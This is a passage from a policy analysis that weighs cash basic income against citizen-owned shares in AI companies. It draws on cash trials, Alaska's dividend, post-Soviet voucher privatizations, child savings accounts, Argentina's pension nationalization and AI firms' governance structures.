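If the same money had gone into locked shares with a 5 percent return, each person would have had almost $37,000 at the end. This is the best evidence for Jensen's view that cash leaves people without a stake in the economy. But the locked shares would not have paid for any of the extra food and rent. Only 61 percent of participants had at least $100 in savings when the trial began, and some participants might have borrowed against the shares or run up other debts while the shares were locked.

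The trial may even overstate how much people would save from a permanent UBI. Recipients knew when the payments would stop, so they had more reason to save than people who expect a monthly check for life.

### After the payments ended

Employers' records show that the $1,000 group still earned and worked less after October 2023, but the gap had narrowed and was small enough to be chance. The researchers surveyed participants until early 2026 to find out whether any effects lasted. In July, they filed a plan for analyzing the answers with the AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register of economics trials. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues write in *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"* that they had analyzed only some of the results by then. The later surveys were shorter and entirely online, so their results will cover fewer topics.

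Smaller American trials have reported better employment results. At least 122 pilots paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people between 2017 and 2025, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In the 30 randomized trials that published employment results, the share of people with a job rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment.

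OpenResearch's results deserve more weight than this average because most other pilots paid less, ended sooner or included far fewer people. Pilots that relied on surveys could also have missed much of a fall in employment. In OpenResearch's own surveys, recipients were only 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job, but the gap was 6.6 points in employers' records. (The 4.1 points in the table combine the two.)

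Even so, the drop in work was only about 4 points, and it came when low-wage workers' pay was rising quickly. The trial can't show how people would respond to $1,000 a month if employers had little work to offer them.

### A yearly dividend for a whole state

A trial with 1,000 recipients is also too small to change wages or create jobs where they live, but Alaska's dividend is large enough to do both. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly share of the returns on a fund built from oil revenue. The payment has usually exceeded $1,000 since 1996, and *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) puts the average at about $3,900 per family.

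Since everyone in Alaska gets the money, Jones and Marinescu couldn't compare recipients with other Alaskans. Instead, they built a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states that resembled the real one before 1982. For example, if a mix of 60 percent of one state and 40 percent of another had closely tracked Alaska's employment for years before then, the mix's later employment would be a reasonable estimate of what Alaska's would have been without the dividend.

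"The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers" found no effect of Alaska's yearly dividend on the share of Alaskans with a job. The share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, or people who wouldn't otherwise have worked may have taken part-time jobs.

Jones and Marinescu think two effects on employment in Alaska roughly canceled out. Studies of lottery winners imply that a payment of this size should reduce employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more people, and research on local spending suggests this should add about 1 point. Consistent with this, jobs held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell to the rest of the country.

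A national UBI might not provide the same boost. Alaska's dividend comes from oil and from investments that are mostly outside the state, so it brings in money that local shops wouldn't otherwise have received. A national payment funded by a token tax or a consumption tax would take money from some Americans before giving it to others. Total spending would rise only if the recipients spent more of it than the taxpayers would have.

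The study's result also depends on how well the synthetic state matches the real one. Some alternative versions show employment rising by as much as 2.8 percentage points, which is hard to believe for such a small payment. The dividend is strong evidence that a modest payment to everyone doesn't cause a collapse in work, but weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to live on.

### Monthly payments and a lump sum in Kenya

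In *Universal Basic Income*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do better with a stream of payments or with one large sum, which neither American program did. The study covered 295 Kenyan villages. The charity GiveDirectly paid every adult in 195 of them, about 23,000 people.

| Villages | What each adult received |
|---|---|
| 44 | About $23 a month for 12 years |
| 80 | About $23 a month for 2 years |
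| 71 | About $500 at the start, in two installments |
| 100 | Nothing |

The researchers surveyed households after roughly two years, when people in all three paid groups had received similar amounts. In villages promised 12 years of payments, profits of village businesses, before counting the owners' own labor, were up by more than half, and the number of businesses outside farming was up by a quarter. The lump sum worked about as well, perhaps better, while two years of monthly payments had noticeably less effect.

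Suppose it costs $250 to open a small shop. Someone with $500 can open it in the first month. Someone who gets $23 a month and saves half of it needs almost 22 months, and if the payments stop after two years, there is little money left to stock it. Someone with ten more years of payments has a better reason to save for the shop. Many people in the 12-year villages turned their monthly income into lump sums by joining savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot.

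This result supports Ackerman and Alstott's argument that a large grant lets people do things that a monthly check doesn't. The lump sum also cost less than a sixth as much as the 12-year income, which adds up to more than $3,200 per adult. That difference is why the economist Andrew Zeitlin found the result so impressive, according to Michigan Public (2023).

Mental health improved in every paid group but least among people who got the lump sum, which gives some support to Van Parijs's side. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this was because these people had taken on the risk of a new business and knew no more money was coming.

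The result doesn't directly support citizen shares, because a Kenyan villager could spend the $500 on the day it arrived. Locked shares provide neither a lump sum nor an income until people are allowed to sell them. Shares that people could cash in after several years, or when they lost a job, would work more like the savings clubs.

Work incentives may also differ between poor and rich countries. The Kenyan payments didn't reduce total working time, because people moved from farm labor for others into their own businesses. That is typical of low- and middle-income countries, where a review of 115 studies found that cash increased work on average, according to the abstract in Knight's *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (2026). In a village where few people can borrow, $500 may be all someone needs to open a profitable shop, whereas a laid-off paralegal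 in Dallas is more likely to need a skill that employers still want.

OpenResearch's trial may also have been a poor test of whether cash creates businesses, because it paid people monthly for a few years, the arrangement that did worst in Kenya.

Land in the villages that received cash rose in value by more than the total paid to households, partly because people improved it and partly because they may have expected it to sell for more. Most villagers farmed their own land, so they shared in the gain, but American renters would not benefit if a UBI raised housing prices.

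### Russia's vouchers

Russia carried out the largest share giveaway in history. From October 1992, every citizen, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles for a 25-ruble fee, and nearly all of the country's 148 million people did. They could sell the voucher for cash, hand it to an investment fund, or use it to bid for shares in a state company before it expired in mid-1994.

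In a typical auction, a company offered a block of shares, and the bidders divided them in proportion to the vouchers they put in. If a factory offered 30,000 shares and people bid 10,000 vouchers, each voucher bought three shares. A voucher bought fewer shares in a popular company than in an obscure one, but ordinary people had almost no reliable information about either.

The public could also bid only for the shares that remained after a company's workers and managers had been allowed to buy some on special terms. In about three quarters of companies, these insiders chose to buy 51 percent. Their price was based on old accounts, and inflation had made it trivially low.

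Many people sold their vouchers quickly. Prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992, and families needed money for food. A voucher sold for as little as about $5 in early 1993 and about $20 a year later, so those who could afford to wait got roughly four times as much. Around a third of all vouchers went to investment funds, some of which were badly run or disappeared.

People who waited for the higher price still didn't get rich. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised on or helped run the program, calculated in *Privatizing Russia* that the auction prices valued all of Russian industry at less than $12 billion. An equal share for each citizen would have been worth about $80.

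Control went mainly to insiders. In *Kremlin Capitalism* (1997), Joseph Blasi, Maya Kroumova and Douglas Kruse found that managers and workers still owned 58 percent of the average privatized Russian company in 1996. Workers held most of those shares, but they rarely organized to use their votes, and managers could threaten the jobs of workers who opposed them.

Some of the oligarchs who took over Russia's oil and metals built their first holdings by buying up vouchers, but several of the most valuable companies changed hands in 1995 under a separate scheme. The government borrowed from a few banks against its shares in companies such as Yukos and Norilsk Nickel, failed to repay, and let the banks arrange auctions that they or their allies won cheaply. These auctions were rigged sales of shares the state still owned, and they could have happened even if Russia had never issued the vouchers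 that people often blame for the oligarchs.

### Czech vouchers and the funds

Czechoslovakia is a better guide to what Americans might do, because its people were less desperate. Prices rose by about 11 percent in 1992, and few Czechs were out of work. Any adult could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for about $35, around a week's wages, and bid the points for shares in state companies. More than 8 million people took part in the first round of privatization in 1992. The Czech Republic held a second round in 1993 and 1994, after Czechoslovakia split.

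The government set a price in points for each company's shares. If people asked for more shares than were available, it raised the price and tried again. If they asked for fewer, it sold what they wanted and lowered the price of the rest. People couldn't legally sell their points, but they could entrust them to a fund in exchange for shares in it.

Few people showed much interest until a fund manager called Harvard Capital & Consulting, which had no connection with the university, promised to pay investors ten times the cost of their booklet after a year and a day. Other funds made similar promises, and millions of people signed up. The program was meant to make citizens shareholders, but in the first round they gave more than 70 percent of all the points to funds before anyone received a share.

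State-controlled banks ran many of the largest funds, so a bank could lend to a company that its own fund partly owned. The bank then had little reason to force out a bad manager if doing so would expose a bad loan. Some of the people who controlled funds and companies stripped them of their assets, which Czechs called "tunneling".

Suppose someone controls a company but owns only 20 percent of it. The company sells a building worth $1 million for $200,000 to a firm that the controller owns outright. The controller gains $800,000 on the building and loses $160,000 on the shares, for a profit of $640,000, which is what the other shareholders lose. Several funds turned themselves into ordinary companies in 1996 to escape stricter rules, and their small investors had few ways to object. A Czech court later tried the founder of the Harvard funds in his absence and convicted him of fraud.

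Scattered ownership was a problem even without theft. In *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic* (1999), a study of 706 Czech firms, Stijn Claessens and Simeon Djankov found that firms with a few large owners were more profitable and productive. The result fits the explanation that someone with a big stake has a reason to watch the managers, though better firms may have attracted large owners in the first place.

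### Which failures could happen again

Weak law caused much of what went wrong in both countries. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova describe how Russian insiders diverted profits and diluted other owners' stakes while courts did little to stop them. Some companies kept their own share registers and could delete shareholders they disliked. In 1994, the Krasnoyarsk aluminum smelter erased a British-based investor's 20 percent stake from its register.

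| What went wrong | Main cause | Risk if Americans received AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Companies deleted shareholders from their records | Weak law | Very low, because independent firms keep the records |
| Controllers sold company assets to themselves cheaply | Weak law | Low, because shareholders can sue, but higher in private companies |
| Insiders bought control before the public could bid | Rules of the program | Low, though many founders already hold shares with extra votes |
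| Poor people sold first, at low prices | Need for cash | High if people can sell |
| People left the decisions to a few funds | Small stakes | High |

American law wouldn't stop people from selling early. People who leave a job can usually withdraw the money in their 401(k), though those who do so before their late fifties generally owe income tax plus a 10 percent penalty. Yanwen Wang, Muxin Zhai and John Lynch studied more than 160,000 departing employees in *Cashing Out Retirement Savings at Job Separation* (2023). About 41 percent took cash, and most of those emptied the account. These employees had jobs that offered a retirement plan, so families with less money might sell citizen shares even faster. A penalty would discourage some early sales, but people who sold anyway would lose part of their money.

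An outright ban on selling the shares could push sales into a gray market. American companies already buy people's future payments from legal settlements for much less than they are worth, and similar firms could offer cash today for a promise to hand over the shares when the lock ended. Congress could make such promises unenforceable, which would protect people from bad deals but leave them unable to borrow against their shares in an emergency.

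People would also let funds make their decisions, as Czechs did, because managing a small holding themselves wouldn't be worth the effort. Someone with $2,220 of shares who studied the market enough to earn an extra percentage point would make $22 more a year. If citizens held their shares through index funds, a few large fund managers would cast most of the votes. Those managers are much better supervised than the Czech funds were, but very few people would still hold the power over AI companies.

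### Whether owners feel that they take part

Jensen's claim that shares let people participate is partly about money and partly about how people see themselves. Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo tested something close to the second part in *Valuing Peace* (2019). Before Israel's March 2015 election, they gave a random group of voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth about $50 or $100, and rewarded them for trading a little each week for up to seven weeks. About 1,300 people took part, including a comparison group without assets, and the researchers gave them no political messages.

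The investors became roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. They were also less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of what conflict could cost the economy. Whether they held Israeli or Palestinian assets made little difference in the end.

The effect is large for such a small sum. OpenResearch's participants got hundreds of times as much in cash, but *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found that the money didn't affect their political participation or most of their political preferences. The two experiments give Jensen's claim some support, but they took place in different countries and covered different issues, so they don't prove that shares engage people more than money does.

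The trading probably mattered as much as the ownership. The investors in Jha and Shayo's study had a reason to look at prices every week. Someone whose shares sat in a locked account until retirement might think about them once a year. To reproduce the effect, a program would have to encourage families to trade, which usually costs small investors money.

Owning shares can also shift attitudes in a direction Bridgewater might not want. For *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Yotam Margalit and Shayo gave people in England money to invest for six weeks. Those who invested in stocks moved to the right on equality and personal responsibility, apparently because they came to trust markets more. American owners of AI stocks might likewise become warier of the strict supervision Jensen favors.

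### How to test shares against cash

The evidence on cash is much better than the evidence on shares, but narrower in scope. Randomized trials show fairly reliably what a few thousand people do with a temporary payment while most of their neighbors work as usual. The voucher programs involved whole countries and real companies. But Russia's economy was collapsing, both countries were still creating their stock markets, and neither had a comparison group that received cash.

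No published trial has given some people AI shares and others cash of equal value. Such a trial could randomly select participants from jobs that AI seems likely to affect, such as customer service, so that some of them would probably lose their jobs during the trial.

| Group | What each person receives for five years |
|---|---|
| Monthly cash | $1,000 a month |
| Yearly cash | $12,000 once a year |
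| Sellable shares | $12,000 of AI shares once a year, which they can sell at any time |
| Locked shares | The same shares, which they can sell only after ten years or if they lose their job |
| Comparison | $50 a month |

Comparing yearly cash with sellable shares would be the most informative. Both are worth the same on the day they arrive, so any lasting difference in saving, work or attitudes would come from receiving the money as shares. Comparing sellable with locked shares would show how many people the lock protects from a bad decision and how many it pushes into debt. Comparing monthly with yearly cash would repeat the Kenyan test in a rich country.

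Each group needs roughly 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people, where *p* is the share of people with jobs and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. If 70 percent of people work, detecting a difference of 4 percentage points takes about 2,060 people per group. With 2,000 people in each of the four main groups, the payments would cost $480 million, almost exactly what all the American pilots paid out between 2017 and 2025.

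Smaller payments wouldn't make a trial cheaper. The token tax would provide only $185 a month per adult in the optimistic case. If the effect on work shrank in proportion to the payment, it would be about 0.8 percentage points, and a trial would need more than 50,000 people in each group to detect it.

Everyone who got AI shares in January would see the same boom or crash, so even a trial with 2,000 shareholders would provide only one test of how people react to the market. The researchers could start new groups every few months and give different people shares in different companies, much as Jha and Shayo assigned different assets. Some people would then make money while others lost it, and the researchers could see whether those who lost money sold at the bottom.

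Trials comparing cash with shares should rely on employers' records and brokerage accounts wherever possible, since OpenResearch's surveys missed much of the fall in employment. They should also track participants' loans and ask people about AI regulation before and after giving them cash or shares.

Even this trial would miss effects that occur only when everyone takes part, such as higher share prices from government purchases or higher rents from a UBI. Researchers in Kenya captured some of these effects by paying whole villages. Paying whole American towns would cost far more, and buying shares for a single town could not move Nvidia's share price.

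If Bridgewater is right that AI could displace 18 percent of jobs within five years, the final results would come too late to guide the first payments. But the researchers would know within a year how many people had sold their shares, and whether the sellers had lost their jobs.

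## Which is harder for politicians to take away?

Jensen's political argument for shares is that people who own them depend less on politicians than people who receive government cash. A five-year trial couldn't test this, because politicians may take decades to turn against a program. Court rulings and the history of older programs provide better evidence.

### Benefits and property

Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid Social Security taxes from 1936 until he retired in 1955. A year later, the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. It also stopped his $55.60 monthly pension under a 1954 law, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

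Nestor sued, and a district court agreed he had a property right to the money. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Someone with a private annuity has a contract with an insurer, but Social Security benefits come from a law, and Congress had kept the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of it. The justices said Congress still couldn't cut people off for "patently arbitrary" reasons, but few cuts would fail that test.

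In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. This protects individuals from officials' mistakes, but it doesn't prevent Congress from cutting everyone's payment. A UBI would probably have the same legal status, so Congress could halve it with an ordinary vote and owe recipients no compensation.

Shares that people own outright have much stronger protection. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay a fair price for any private property it takes. If it took back someone's $2,220 of shares, it would owe them about $2,220, so it would gain nothing.

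How strong this protection is depends on the terms of the shares. Suppose people can't sell their shares, vote them or borrow against them, and the law that created the program lets Congress change the rules at any time. A court might decide that the shares are closer to Nestor's pension than to ordinary stock.

Congress can also tax shares without paying compensation. If someone draws $2,220 a year from their shares, a 20 percent tax on withdrawals leaves them with $1,776, as would a 20 percent cut in a cash payment of the same size. A higher tax on all investment income might be harder to pass than a cut in UBI, because wealthy shareholders would fight the tax. They would have little reason to fight a UBI cut or a tax that applied only to citizen shares.

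The Constitution also doesn't require Congress to keep buying shares, so no court would make the government compensate people if Congress stopped. If purchases ended after five years, people in the earlier example would keep their $12,300, which would grow to about $22,000 by year 17 instead of the $57,400 they expected.

Voters sometimes protect benefits that courts won't. About 70 million Americans receive Social Security, and Congress has rarely cut it. In 1983, Congress raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but phased in the change over about four decades. Someone who retires at 65 now gets about 13 percent less a month because of the change. A UBI would have several times as many recipients, so an explicit cut might be even harder to pass. But if the law didn't link the payment to prices, inflation could reduce its value without a vote in Congress.

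### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska's experience supports Jensen's complaint about government cash. Voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, which requires the state to save at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties. Politicians can't spend the principal without another amendment, but they can spend what the fund earns.

For more than three decades, the state calculated the dividend by adding up the fund's net income over five years, taking 21 percent of the total, and dividing half of that among eligible residents. In 2016, legislators approved about $1.36 billion for dividends under this formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it, and each eligible resident received $1,022.

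A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the state pay residents the dividend without a yearly vote. But the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the amendment protects only money going into the fund, so the legislature must approve the dividend every year and the governor can veto it.

| Year | Dividend | What the formula would have paid |
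|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,000 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | About $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs | About $3,650 |

The 2015 and 2016 dividend figures come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, and the 2026 figure comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported what the formula would have paid in 2025. That year's dividend was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

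Payments have also varied widely from year to year. In 2022, when oil prices were high and the governor was running for re-election, residents received $3,284, nearly three times as much as the year before. The oil money alone could explain the increase, but politicians who set the payment every year have an incentive to raise it before an election.

The Permanent Fund has grown to $91.9 billion and sent $3.8 billion to the state budget, about two-thirds of the revenue legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026). The dividend now competes with schools and other services for that money. Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that a $1,000 dividend costs the state $674 million, while the full dividend under the formula would have cost $2.4 billion. The governor's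 budget included the full amount, but it would have left a $1.5 billion deficit and used more than half of the state's main reserve.

Alaska's constitution therefore protects the pool of investments but not the payments from it. A federal public wealth fund like the one in Sanders' bill would have even less protection, because Congress would create it with an ordinary law and could change it with another.

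If Alaskans owned the fund personally, each resident would have about $124,000. Withdrawing 4 percent a year would give each of them almost $5,000 annually, and no governor could veto it. But the state would lose most of its flexible revenue and would probably have to tax residents to pay for schools.

Alaska's record is more encouraging for cash payments than the cuts suggest. The state has paid a dividend every year since 1982, through oil crashes, recessions and changes of party. Politicians have easily reduced the payment but have never abolished it.

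### Accounts for children in Britain and the United States

Britain's Child Trust Fund shows what happens when a government ends a program of personal accounts. The scheme began in 2005 and gave most children born from September 2002 onward £250, or £500 if their family had a low income, to invest until they turned 18. The government also promised each child a second payment at age seven.

On 24 May 2010, less than three weeks after a general election, a new government announced that, to reduce the budget deficit, it would end the payments. Ministers could make some of the cuts by regulation, so by August they had reduced the payment at birth to £50 and stopped the payment at age seven. Ending the program required the *Savings Accounts and Health in Pregnancy Grant Act 2010*, which excluded children born after 2 January 2011.

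The government left the existing accounts alone, and families could keep adding money. It had put £2 billion into 6.3 million accounts, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023). Children kept the payments they had already received, so a child who turned seven in June 2010 had both, but one who turned seven that September never got the second.

This is close to what we'd expect from Jensen's argument. The government left people's existing property alone but broke its promises, even though both were part of the same program. But part of the reason it could end the program quickly is that the children who would lose most couldn't vote, and many weren't born yet. Bridgewater's plan would give shares to adults, who would notice if the next year's shares didn't arrive.

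Owners can also lose track of what they own. By April 2026, more than a fifth of the accounts that had matured, about 827,000 of 3.8 million, were still unclaimed, according to ClearScore's *How to find a Child Trust Fund*. HM Treasury's *Government steps up drive to reconnect young people* (2026) puts the average unclaimed account at £2,200 and announces a taskforce to find the owners. Some young people may have deliberately left their money invested, but a monthly payment into a bank account is much harder to forget.

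Fees can shrink an account even if politicians leave it alone. Providers could charge up to 1.5 percent a year on the standard accounts, which invested in stocks. If £250 earned 5 percent a year for 18 years, it would grow to about £600 without fees, but to about £465 with the maximum fee.

The United States recently started a similar program. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 in a "Trump Account" for any American child born from 2025 through 2028 whose parent requests it. The money goes into funds that track US stock indexes and charge at most 0.1 percent a year. Families have been able to add up to $5,000 a year since 4 July 2026.

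Children generally can't withdraw the money until the year they turn 18. After that, they usually owe income tax on the gains they withdraw. As with a 401(k), they also usually owe a penalty for withdrawing early, with exceptions for college costs and a first home. At a 5 percent return, the $1,000 would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18.

Anthropic wants to extend these accounts to adults. It is too early to know whether Congress will leave them alone, but the deposits already have an end date. A child born on 1 January 2029 will get no deposit unless Congress extends the program, just as a British child born on 3 January 2011 got none.

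Requiring parents to make a request could also exclude the families with the least wealth. In Britain, parents didn't open 28 percent of the accounts, disproportionately in low-income families, so the tax authority opened them. If the same proportion of American parents didn't make a request and the government didn't do it for them, about a million children a year would miss the $1,000.

### Argentina's pension accounts

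Argentina's government took away workers' personal pension accounts. Since 1994, many workers had put part of their wages into accounts with private companies instead of the state system. In October 2008, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that the state would take over all ten private pension funds. They held about $30 billion for 9.5 million people, according to PBS's *The Empty ATM* (2008), or roughly $3,200 each.

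The Senate approved the takeover by 46 votes to 18 only a month after the announcement, according to MercoPress' *Government hails nationalization of pension funds* (2008). Mesa-Lago explains in *La ley de reforma de la previsión social argentina* that the law ended individual accounts and moved workers into the public system, in which current workers' contributions pay for current pensions. This replaced workers' account balances with a promise from the state to pay them a pension.

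The government said it was protecting retirees from the financial crisis, which had cut the value of the funds by about 40 percent that year. Critics thought it wanted the money, and one opposition leader accused it of trying to "loot the funds of pensioners" (MercoPress, 2008).

Many savers didn't defend their accounts. *Measuring the Individual-Level Determinants of Social Insurance Preferences*, a survey study of the takeover, found that the people most dissatisfied with their accounts' performance were more likely to support it. This is a serious concern for a plan based on AI stocks, because people might be least willing to defend their shares after a crash, when a politician could offer them a guaranteed payment instead.

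*Coalitions, Institutions, and Nationalizations* (Malnight, 2013) compares Argentina with Hungary, which took over private pension accounts soon afterward. It attributes such takeovers to weak institutions combined with the kind of coalition in power. Hungary's government told savers that they would lose future state pension rights if they kept their private accounts. About 97 percent gave the accounts up, so the government didn't need to seize them directly.

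US courts would probably make the government pay for accounts it seized. But locked accounts are more vulnerable than shares in people's own brokerage accounts. The lock that stops people from selling too early also stops them from moving their money if they expect a seizure, and the government already knows where it all is.

### What makes a program last

Saunders argues in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen* that benefits people have fought for are harder to take away than gifts from the powerful. He thinks the New Deal of the 1930s lasted because organized workers forced politicians to accept it, whereas AI executives are now designing the compensation for the disruption they cause. He acknowledges that Germany's social insurance is a good counterexample. Otto von Bismarck created it in the 1880s to weaken the socialists, who had not won it from him, and it has survived for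 more than a century.

The safest design for citizen shares would give people ordinary stock that they could move to any broker, in yearly amounts large enough that most voters would miss them if they stopped. It would also let people sell their shares, and poor families would probably sell first. A cash program could be almost as secure if it paid nearly everyone, rose automatically with prices and had its own source of revenue. A Congress with enough votes could undo either design by rewriting the law, but the shares people already held would be harder to take away.

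### Who would control the companies

Shares could also give people some control over AI companies, but Anthropic's filing to go public in October shows how little power a shareholder's vote can carry. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

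A single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold it through their own holding company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they can do so without losing this majority. They lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

If the government spent a full year's $600 billion on Anthropic shares, citizens would own about a third of the company. Assuming all the other shares carried equal votes, citizens would have about 17 percent of the votes on matters the founders control. Individual American investors vote only around 30 percent of their shares, according to Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes. At that rate, citizens would cast votes worth about 5 percent of the total.

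The structure could protect citizens as well as exclude them. Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to release a dangerous model to raise profits couldn't replace most of the board. But this helps only if the trustees and founders use their power well. The company could also change the trust's power by amending the arrangement.

A public wealth fund would solve the turnout problem by voting all its shares together. But it couldn't outvote the founders of a company like Anthropic unless it acquired some of their special votes, as it would under Sanders' levy. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that the stakes AI companies might donate to the government would probably carry no votes, or be only a contractual share of revenue.

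The government has other ways to control AI companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention that the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. No minority shareholder could have done that. If the aim is safer AI, regulation is a much more direct tool than buying shares, as long as owning the shares doesn't make the government or the public reluctant to regulate.

### Whether owners would resist regulation

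Windfall Trust warns that a government with a stake in AI companies might protect their profits. The problem would be worse if the government owned part of OpenAI but none of its competitors, because it could gain by favoring OpenAI. It might also protect established companies from startups.

Saunders points out that the government already regulates AI companies and buys from them. It has imperfectly managed a similar conflict of interest with defense contractors for decades, but ownership would add a third interest. He compares the result to a country that lives on oil money, where politics becomes a fight over dividing the income and the government has less need to answer to taxpayers. He admits the comparison is loose, because AI profits come from a working economy and the government would still have to collect them.

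Citizen shares would move part of this conflict from the government to voters. Suppose a safety rule delays new models and lowers the value of AI companies by 10 percent. Someone with $12,300 of AI shares would lose $1,230. If they instead held $12,300 of a broad index with a fifth of its value in AI companies, and the other shares kept their value, they would lose about $250.

The best reply is that citizens would also suffer from an AI disaster. If an accident would cost each person $50,000, the rule would be worth its cost to the owner of AI shares if it cut the chance of an accident by at least 2.5 percentage points, and to the index investor if it cut the chance by at least half a point. A founder with $10 billion of stock would lose $1 billion from the same rule, and so has a far stronger financial reason to oppose it than either the owner of AI shares or the index investor.

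Accidents can also cause shareholders large losses. Tokyo Electric Power lost around 90 percent of its market value in the three months after the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011. People who plan to hold AI shares for decades therefore have a reason to want rules that prevent a catastrophe, even if the rules reduce next year's profits.

But voters may not weigh the two risks this way, because they can see a $1,230 loss in their account but can't see an accident that was prevented. A company fighting a safety bill could send every shareholder an estimate of what the bill would cost them. That message would be much weaker if citizens held a broad index instead, which is a political reason to prefer an index, in addition to the financial ones.

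Competition policy works differently, because most of a monopoly's gains come from its customers. Suppose AI companies use their market power to overcharge customers by $100 billion a year, and all the customers are American. The average adult pays $370 more. If citizens own 5 percent of the companies, each gets back less than $20 in extra profits. Even if they own 55 percent, each gets back about $200, which is less than the extra $370 they paid.

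Sales abroad can reverse the result. If foreigners pay half of the $100 billion, the average American adult pays only $185 more, and would come out almost $20 ahead if citizens owned 55 percent of the companies. Citizens might then have a reason to oppose breaking up the AI companies, at the expense of people in other countries. But in the first years of Bridgewater's plan, citizens would own so little of the companies that they would still do better with more competition.

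### Whether cash creates the same dependence

People who receive cash from a token tax also depend on AI companies' sales. If a safety rule reduced those sales by 10 percent, the tax would raise 10 percent less, and a yearly payment of $2,220 would fall by $222. The table compares this drop with the effect on the other arrangements after five years, assuming the rule also lowers AI companies' share prices by 10 percent and doesn't affect the rest of the economy.

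| What people receive | Loss on existing savings | Loss on each later payment or grant |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from a token tax | None | $222 |
| AI shares bought with a token tax | $1,230 | $222 |
| Broad index bought with a token tax | About $250 | $222 |
| Cash from a broad consumption tax | None | Close to nothing |

Cash from a token tax could therefore create a strong dependence even without shares. If sales were permanently 10 percent lower, losing $222 a year would be equivalent to losing about $4,400 today, assuming an interest rate of 5 percent. Bridgewater's plan would create this dependence through the tax and add another through the shares.

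Tobacco provides a real example. In a 1998 settlement, US cigarette companies agreed to pay the states yearly amounts that depend partly on how many cigarettes the companies sell. In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict against it. Dozens of states asked the court for a smaller bond because they feared the company would stop paying them. They sided with Philip Morris even though they had recently sued it and owned no tobacco shares.

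Tobacco revenue didn't stop states from regulating tobacco, though. Many later raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in restaurants and bars. State governments depended on the revenue, but most voters didn't smoke and received no payments from it. AI payments that went directly to every voter could create more resistance to regulation.

A broad consumption tax would weaken this link for shares as well as cash. If the government used the tax to buy a broad index, people would still lose about $250 when the safety rule lowered AI share prices, but the rule would hardly affect later purchases.
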